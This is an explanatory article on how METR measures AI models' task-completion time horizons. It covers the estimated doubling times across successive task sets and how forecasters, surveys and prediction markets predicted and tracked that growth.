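# Will METR's AI time-horizon doubling time hold? Forecasts, markets and results

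## How fast is METR's time horizon doubling, and how sure is the figure?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do on their own. It is best known for its chart of leading models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. This is not how long the model itself works, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

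The time horizon of the best models has grown exponentially since 2019, so the natural way to state its growth rate is as a doubling time in months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say METR's chart convinced many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially and helped set off calls for a slowdown.

METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months in March 2025 and about 3.6 months in November 2026. The gap overstates how much has changed, because METR's original task set already gives 3.6 months if the trend line starts in 2024 instead of 2019.

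### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It uses 170 tasks, now known as Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0). Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The team wrote the other 66, small steps that take one to 30 seconds, so that even models from 2019 would get something right. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips.

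METR first times human professionals on the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times. The people METR hires start each task without prior context, as a new employee or a freelancer would, so someone who already knows the code may need much less than an hour for a "one-hour" task. In a small check on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintain it.

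Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. An automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve for each AI model, linking its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, t is how long the task takes a human. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each AI model: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance on a 24-minute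 task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the measure's limitations that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

The last step is a straight line through the horizons of frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when they came out. The line relates the logarithm of the horizon to the release date. If b is its slope per month, then:

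doubling time D = ln 2 / b

growth per year = 2^(12/D)

A doubling time of 7 months means growth of 3.3x a year, 4 months means 8x, and 3.6 months means 10x. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the straight-line trend comes from the data rather than from the estimation method.

### The reported rates

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period, it rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The team already suspected that the pace had picked up. The o3 result was well above the long-run trend line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months. This faster recent pace is probably the source of a common mix-up. Newsroom America's *METR's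 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but the headline figure was seven months.

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR remeasured 14 models and published doubling times for several starting years. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them.

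| Models released since | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223), or 6.4 months | 197 days, or 6.5 months | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211), or 5.4 months | 131 days (107–161), or 4.3 months | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days, or 3.6 months | 89 days, or 2.9 months | 17x |

The TH1.1 figure for 2019 borrows the old TH1.0 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not run again.

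Within a column, the change in starting year alone roughly halves the doubling time. Within the 2023 row, changing the tasks shortens it by another fifth, even though both trend lines use mostly the same AI models. METR traced this second reduction to older models scoring lower on the new tasks (its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and newer ones scoring higher (GPT-5 rose by 55%). It concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend.

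The November 2026 figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report on its third task set, Time Horizon 2 (TH2). They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is faster than the TH1.1 line from 2023, slower than the TH1.1 line from 2024, and almost the same as the TH1.0 line from 2024. METR's tables had contained both 3.6 and 2.9 months since January, so the drop in headline figures from seven months to four to 3.6 is not clear evidence of steady acceleration. A commentary on the January release, *METR Time Horizons*, already described growth of about 10x a year, which is the 3.6-month rate.

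METR's interval for the TH1.1 line from 2023 extends about 20% either side of the central figure. If the November estimate of 3.6 months has a similar proportional error, the range is roughly 3 to 4.4 months. The record horizons imply a similar doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on TH1.1, and going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. At most 21 months passed between that release and METR's November report, so each doubling took at most 4.4 months on average. If the 27-hour model came out in September, the average is about four months. This check is crude because the two horizons come from different task sets.

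News coverage has somewhat overstated the 27-hour figure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can finish tasks that take people about a work week. Twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half working days, and the figure is for a 50% chance of success.

The right starting year depends on whether the trend changed in 2024. The research group Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If that change of pace was lasting, a line fitted from 2019 averages two different periods and understates the current speed. A line fitted from a later year rests on fewer models, so a couple of strong releases can tilt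 it. In August 2025 the LessWrong writer ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. His 2024 figure is six weeks longer than the one Kwa and colleagues got from that year's models, which suggests that a single year of data gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

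The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data. The curves fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A doubling time summarizes the AI models used to fit the trend, and using it to forecast requires assuming that the same trend will continue.

### The ceiling of the task set

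By early 2026 the best models had nearly outgrown TH1.1. The record so far shows the effect on the error bars:

| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
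| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

All six rows are TH1.1 readings. The first five are METR's figures from January, before it corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. TH1.1 has few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long those take a person. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give little information about where its success rate falls to one half. They rule out a low horizon much more firmly than a high one, which is why the upper bound is 66 hours even though no task in the set is longer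 than 30.

In a March 2026 research note, METR ranked the choice of tasks as a larger source of error than the choice of analysis. With only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours long, the selection often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For example, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% that are public. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR attributed the drop to a handful of RE-Bench problems at which Opus 4.6 happens to excel.

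Analysis choices have smaller effects, though some are odd. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better. The logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

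METR was least sure about noise in the task lengths. A single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. METR's rough correction cuts the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25–40% and barely changes those of models before Opus 4.5. Because the correction is larger for recent models, it also affects the doubling time, but a 30% cut at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen it by only 6 or 7%. Such a cut removes about half a doubling, and two years at the TH1.1 pace since 2024 contain about eight.

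On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it would have to build longer ones. The resulting TH2, according to Newsroom America, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, on which the models do less well.

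### Two reanalyses

Kwa and colleagues argued from the start that the slope of their trend line was more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. If a task set contains easy problems, every AI model gets a longer horizon, and the line moves up without getting steeper. Two outside analyses from late 2026 bear on that argument.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They estimated each task's difficulty from the TH1.1 results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, then plotted difficulty against human time using whatever rising curve fitted best. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time barely predicts whether an AI model will complete a task. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore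 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and cover the same distance on METR's chart. On tasks held back from the fitting, their curves predicted success better than a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures, though most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Those are GPT-4-era models. A trend line that starts in 2023 or early 2024 has its lower end in this range, so the fastest published doubling times rely on data from the range where a horizon in minutes is least meaningful. This is a reason for particular caution about the 2.9-month figure.

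Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, however, and one of their results supports it. They also calculated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of steadily growing ability, even where the minutes on its axis are off. They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in the same straight line for tasks longer than the old range, and that a flat or steep stretch there would distort the doubling time again. The 27-hour reading on TH2 is close to the top of that range.

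The other reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), examined the human time for each task, which METR treats as exactly known. It carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of the average, raises horizons by 28–47%.

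Both results follow from the logarithm. Multiplying every task length by 2.3 adds the same constant to every point on the chart and doesn't change the slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the public data could not test, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Stronger people finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for the typical professional, and the time horizons of the newest AI models would be underestimated. For illustration, if measured length grew only as the 0.9 power of true length, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.2 months. In March, METR was worried about the opposite bias, that the lengths of long tasks were overestimated. Nobody has yet measured how far the two cancel out. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test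 whether stronger people were given the harder tasks.

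## What did forecasters and markets predict, and how have they done?

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have bet directly on METR's doubling time. On March 8, 2026, traders in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under 4 months, 70% to one under 4.5 months and 5% to one over 7 months. Their median was about 3.9 months, close to METR's November estimate of 3.6 months. But the question stays open until December 31, and its resolution rule could give a different number from METR's.

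### The question about the rate

The same question appears in a yearly forecasting survey run by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The judge finds the last model to set a time-horizon record in 2026, takes every record-setting model from the 12 months up to its release, and calculates the doubling time by fitting a trend line to their horizons, as METR does. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February, one trader calculated that the window held seven models and the answer would be 3.7 months if METR published nothing more. Each new record moves the window forward, and older models drop out of the fit.

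A result counts only if the AI system uses no more computing power than the wages of a person doing the same task would buy. The system also can't make many attempts and have an automatic grader pick the best. The judge, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, may include models that come out in 2026 even if METR measures them later.

The clause on new task sets now matters most. If METR releases "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length", the judge will use it. TH2 has more open-ended work than TH1.1, so a ten-hour task in TH2 may be harder for an AI model than one in TH1.1. Lifland will have to decide whether the two sets are comparable.

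The market odds of a doubling time under three months rose early in the year. Before the survey closed on January 25, a trader bet 12,000 units of play money against that outcome at a price of 7%. The trader had pointed out that growth that fast would mean four doublings in 2026, to a time horizon of roughly 80 hours. Days later, METR released TH1.1, which put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 2.9 months. By March 8, the price was 18%.

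Other forecasters moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months and said Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations, even after two earlier models had beaten them. *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, predicted that growth of 10x a year would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November rate is still 10x a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet, though it could still come in 2027.

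The survey's record gives some reason to take its participants seriously. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the two organizers, analyzes the 2025 round, which had more than 400 entrants. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland says the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Some of the AI Futures Project's staff predicted too much benchmark progress, including on RE-Bench, which supplies some of METR's longest tasks.

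### Forecasts of the best horizon

Other forecasts were about the horizon's length, not its growth rate. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) covers models released by August 31. In mid-December 2025, traders gave a 44% chance that the best 50% horizon would be under 8 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of seven months or more, according to the market's description. By February 7, 2026, they had cut that to 12%, and their most likely range was 12 to 16 hours. Between those dates, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and switched to TH1.1.

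Opus 4.6 then seemed to fall in the 12-to-16-hour range, with a first estimate of 14.5 hours. In March METR fixed a modeling error and the estimate fell to 12 hours, as the commenter tdko noted. The exact figure was 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute below the range. Claude Mythos Preview probably made the one-minute shortfall irrelevant in May. METR added the model to its chart with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that its horizon was in that region. In February traders had given only a 21% chance to 16 hours or more.

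That would be weaker evidence of fast growth than the market's description suggests. The description equates 16 hours with a 4.5-month doubling time, but it starts from GPT-5's old reading of 2.28 hours. On TH1.1, GPT-5 has a horizon of 3.6 hours, and reaching 16 hours from there by the end of August 2026 requires a doubling time of about six months. METR published its 27-hour figure too late to count, three weeks after the market's two-month waiting period ended on October 31.

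Four forecasts covered the period to the end of 2026. The earliest was an informal poll of METR staff, which their colleague Nikola posted on LessWrong in late 2025. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours, and 10 respondents gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Both estimates assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure. The staff gave that only about a 60% chance, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. One reader objected that a median above 20 hours was far above the trend. The record was then 2 hours 42 minutes, and growth since o3 had looked more like one doubling every seven months.

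Cotra (2026) published a median forecast of 24 hours in mid-January, before she joined METR. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median because growth might have sped up. On February 1, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* were slightly more cautious. They gave a 53% chance of more than 20 hours, 34% of more than 24 and 27% of more than 30.

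Cotra gave up on her forecast within two months. METR's set included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. In March, Cotra wrote that she no longer thought AI agents were likely to be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that their horizon would be over 100 hours if METR could measure it.

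The table converts these forecasts into doubling times, counting from the release of the record-holding model at the time to December 31, 2026. The medians for the staff poll and the market are interpolated from the published odds.

| Forecast | Date | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff poll | Late 2025 | About 22 hours | 4.4 months |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
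| Manifold traders | February 2026 | About 20 hours | 6.8 months |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | Under 3.5 months |

METR's 27-hour result is slightly above the three earlier medians and well inside the ranges around them. The staff poll implies a nearly 40% chance of a horizon that long. Cotra's revised guess is far too high so far, even though it implies a doubling time close to METR's 3.6 months. The Manifold market and Cotra's forecasts run to December 31, so another record before then could still change these comparisons.

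Cotra's other predictions for 2026 suggest that her January forecasts were generally too cautious. In August, Cotra (2026) reviewed ten tasks that she had expected AI to manage or fail at by the end of the year, and judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while video and practical planning were roughly on schedule.

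### Why 27 hours and 3.6 months seem to disagree

Forecasts implying a doubling every four to seven months came close to the right horizon, even though METR says the doubling time is 3.6 months. The measured horizons also imply a doubling time longer than 3.6 months. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours when METR first measured it, and the best public models a year later reached 27 hours. That is a factor of 5.6, or 2.5 doublings in 12 months, which is one every 4.8 months.

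Part of the explanation is that a fitted line uses every record, while an endpoint comparison uses only the first and last. Suppose the record rises from 5 hours to 20 over a year, with a new record every three months. The endpoints give a doubling time of six months, whatever the records in between. If the records are 5, 9, 12, 15 and 20 hours, the fitted line gives 6.3 months. If they are 5, 6, 10, 18 and 20 hours, it gives 5.4 months, because most of the growth comes in the middle of the year, which makes the line steeper.

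This effect is too small to explain the whole gap. With five evenly spaced records that start at 4.8 hours and end at 27, even the most lopsided path gives a fitted doubling time of about four months. METR's line may also cover more than the last 12 months.

The change of task set probably matters more. METR measured Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours on TH1.0 and the 27 hours on TH2. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the 27 hours would fit that rate if Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 2.7 hours on TH2. That is a bit over half its TH1.0 figure, and the choice of tasks often shifts results by at least that much. A line through measurements from one task set is therefore a better guide to the growth rate than two measurements from different sets.

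The same problem explains Cotra's miss in March. A time horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 50 hours by mid-September or 75 by late November. METR's highest measurement on the new tasks was 27 hours. Either the 12-hour measurement was too high, which is easily possible given its wide error bars, or TH2 gives lower horizons for the same ability.

The outcome of the Manifold question on the doubling time could depend on which readings Lifland uses. A crude trend line through Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and the new 27-hour reading gives a doubling time of about 4.5 months if the newest model came out in mid-September, and 5.6 months if it came out in mid-November. In March, traders gave only a 29% chance to 4.5 months or more. If Lifland instead uses TH2 readings throughout, the answer should be closer to METR's 3.6 months, though the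 12-month window could still shift it away from that figure. The first calculation mixes task sets, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did in its long-run trend line.

### The panel that expected slower growth

The most cautious forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

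Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes log2(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings. There were 8.4 months left in the year, so the median expert expected a doubling about every seven months. That is METR's original long-run rate, which METR had already said was out of date. The superforecasters' median implies almost the same pace, and the public's median implies a doubling about every 8.4 months.

The forecasts began to look low before the survey closed. On May 8 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. METR's 27-hour figure is for a 50% chance of success, so it can't be compared directly with these forecasts. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as METR found in 2025, the best model's 80% horizon would now be between 4.5 and 6.8 hours.

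The panel's longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. As a group, the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from their median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, and each doubling would take about 29 months even if the horizon reached eight hours at the very start of 2030. The two medians come from separate questions, though, so no single expert need have held both views.

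Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above the Mythos Preview reading from May. At seven months per doubling, a model would reach it in about February 2027, and at 3.6 months, in October 2026. The panel's dates are therefore probably too late, unless growth slows well below even the old rate or METR's new tasks give much lower 80% horizons.

### How much a few months of data can mislead

Late in 2025, many people thought growth had already slowed. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* (2025) asked whether the doubling time would stay above six months for at least four months before 2026. Traders put the chance at 84% on November 2, 2025, but it had fallen to 18% by February 7, 2026.

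The traders disagreed on how to measure the rate. One compared GPT-5, released in August, with o3, released in April, and got a doubling time of 6.5 months. Another replied that GPT-5 had more than doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was less than six months old, so the doubling time had to be under six months. On the new tasks in TH1.1, which came later, the comparison with o3 gives 4.4 months and the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 2.9.

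The odds fell partly because of the market's rules. On November 30 its creator explained that the answer would be yes only if, for four months in a row, no new model doubled the record from six months earlier. A trader had worked out that, to prevent a yes, the next model had to come out before December 7 and have a horizon of at least 220 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out in November, and in December METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, so a single new model was enough to undo the apparent slowdown. The market had only 18 traders and very little money in it, so the exact odds mean little.

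The 12-month window in AI Digest's question should be less erratic if METR measures enough models. In mid-August, METR's chart still had no entries newer than Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a published horizon. If few of the year's record-setting models are measured on the same task set, one strong model could move the final answer by several of the market's half-month brackets.

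## Why might the doubling time shorten, hold or lengthen?

If the fast pace since 2024 came from a training method that companies could scale up cheaply for a while, the doubling time should lengthen once that method becomes expensive. If AI systems now do enough research to speed up their own development, the doubling time should shorten. METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far and no clear speed-up, although METR did find a speed-up inside Anthropic.

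### A one-off boost from reinforcement learning

Companies train their models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as coding problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. RL at first used a tiny share of the computing power, so companies could scale up RL tenfold, and then tenfold again, without a much bigger budget. Once RL takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong commentary on the January release, predicted that companies would reach that point in 2026 or 2027 and that the doubling time would go back to seven months.

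If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months for two years, it would double 6.9 times, compared with 3.4 times at the old rate. If growth then returned to the old rate, the horizon would stay about 11 times longer than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

The timing supports this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 gives a rough idea of how much RL can add. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the two models were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI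 found no acceleration on one coding benchmark, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent RL training has not focused on that setup.

However, heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. One reader of the LessWrong thread *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on software tasks. RL may therefore have helped before models began to reason at length.

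The argument for a slowdown also assumes that pretraining doesn't improve much. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought slower progress was plausible because RL on a fixed pretrained model might bring diminishing returns, and GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Those improvements may have offset any decline in the gains from RL.

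In the commentary's scenario, growth starts to slow in 2026, which looks wrong so far, but doesn't fully return to the old rate until 2027. But a slowdown in the last few months might not show up in METR's figure. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for 20 months and then every seven months for four, a line fitted to evenly spaced models over the whole two years would still give a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

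### Slower growth in computing power

*METR Time Horizons* also cites work by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that training compute and time horizons had both grown by 3–4x a year. If horizons rise in proportion to compute, growth of 3.5x a year gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, close to METR's original estimate. Compute growth of 2x a year would lengthen it to 12 months.

Horizons have recently grown faster than that relationship predicts. If compute still grows 3.5x a year while horizons grow 10x, horizons are rising as roughly the 1.8 power of compute. Slowing compute growth to 2x a year would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 6.5. This assumes that algorithmic progress would slow along with compute, which is partly reasonable because researchers need compute to test their ideas, but gains from more efficient training methods could continue.

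According to the commentary, companies should be able to keep scaling until about 2030, after which the cost would run into trillions of dollars. METR's November figure is therefore too early to test this argument.

### Evidence for a steady rate

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted their 2019–2025 data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That result covered only METR's own tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR looked for the same pattern in nine benchmarks. It took models' published scores, estimated how long people need for each benchmark's tasks and fitted a similar logistic curve. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed a steepness of 0.6, the average on its own tasks.

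On science questions, math contests and programming problems, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of that range, with a doubling time of about four months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains.

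A time horizon means little unless task length predicts difficulty. METR left video questions out of the main comparison because questions about longer videos are not reliably harder. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored only ten points lower on the longest videos than on the shortest.

The comparison makes it less likely that METR's trend is a quirk of its tasks, but it doesn't show that the rate will last. The benchmarks cover much of the same period, including the rapid growth of RL. Their tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to use for RL. METR adds that people may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make typical progress look faster than it is.

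Estimates of the doubling time have also kept getting shorter. In August 2025, LessWrong writer Ryan Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at 135 days. In a March 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, he lowered the estimate to roughly 3.5 months, or 107 days. By then METR had measured the strong models of late 2025 and switched to TH1.1, so the revision alone doesn't show that growth sped up during the year.

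Greenblatt also went from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting clearly faster progress, partly because he thought companies would put much more computing power into training, probably mostly into pretraining. Another reason was that better software for directing AI agents seemed to help more on very large tasks than he had thought.

### Superexponential growth

An AI system that reliably noticed and fixed its own mistakes could in principle finish a task of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If developers build such a system, the horizon must double infinitely many times in a finite period, which requires the doubling time to shorten.

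In a simple model, an AI agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour the task would take a human. A horizon of 27 hours then means one fatal mistake every 39 hours on average (27 / ln 2), and halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon. If developers halve the rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. If they instead reduce the rate by a fixed amount each time, the horizon becomes unlimited when the rate reaches zero.

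Forecasters often model superexponential growth by making each doubling a fixed percentage shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

D + D(1 − r) + D(1 − r)² + … = D / r

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 / 0.15, or about 27 months. The table compares that path with a constant doubling time, starting from a 27-hour horizon.

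| Doublings | 50% time horizon | Time if each takes 4 months | Time if each is 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 hours | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 216 hours | 12 months | 10.3 months |
| 5 | 864 hours | 20 months | 14.8 months |
| 10 | About 27,600 hours | 40 months | 21.4 months |
| Infinitely many | Unlimited | Never | 26.7 months |

The result is very sensitive to r. A 10% reduction gives 40 months, and a 5% reduction gives 80. The early doublings are little help in choosing between these values, because after three doublings the paths in the table are less than two months apart, while a factor-of-two error in one horizon corresponds to a four-month shift.

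The past data have the same problem. Going from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 15.6 doublings in about 93 months. Those endpoints fit a path where each doubling takes 6% less time than the one before, with the first taking nine months and the last 3.7. They fit equally well with a single change at the start of 2024, from seven months per doubling to 4.8. The two paths never differ by more than a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the error that METR's choice of tasks often causes. But the first path reaches an unlimited horizon less than five years after November 2026, while the second doubles only 12 more times in that period. The endpoints come from different task sets, so these numbers are only an illustration.

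Epoch AI compared several curves, including a hyperbola, and found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best on most of its measures. This is modest evidence for a one-time change of pace, because a curve with more adjustable parameters can fit the past better without predicting the future better. The same problem applies to Moss's four curves.

Greenblatt thinks superexponential growth has already begun on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI agent can write tests for such a task and keep improving its program until the tests pass, so it can recover from most mistakes. In March 2026 he guessed that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On two large software projects, his agents did what looked like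 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low.

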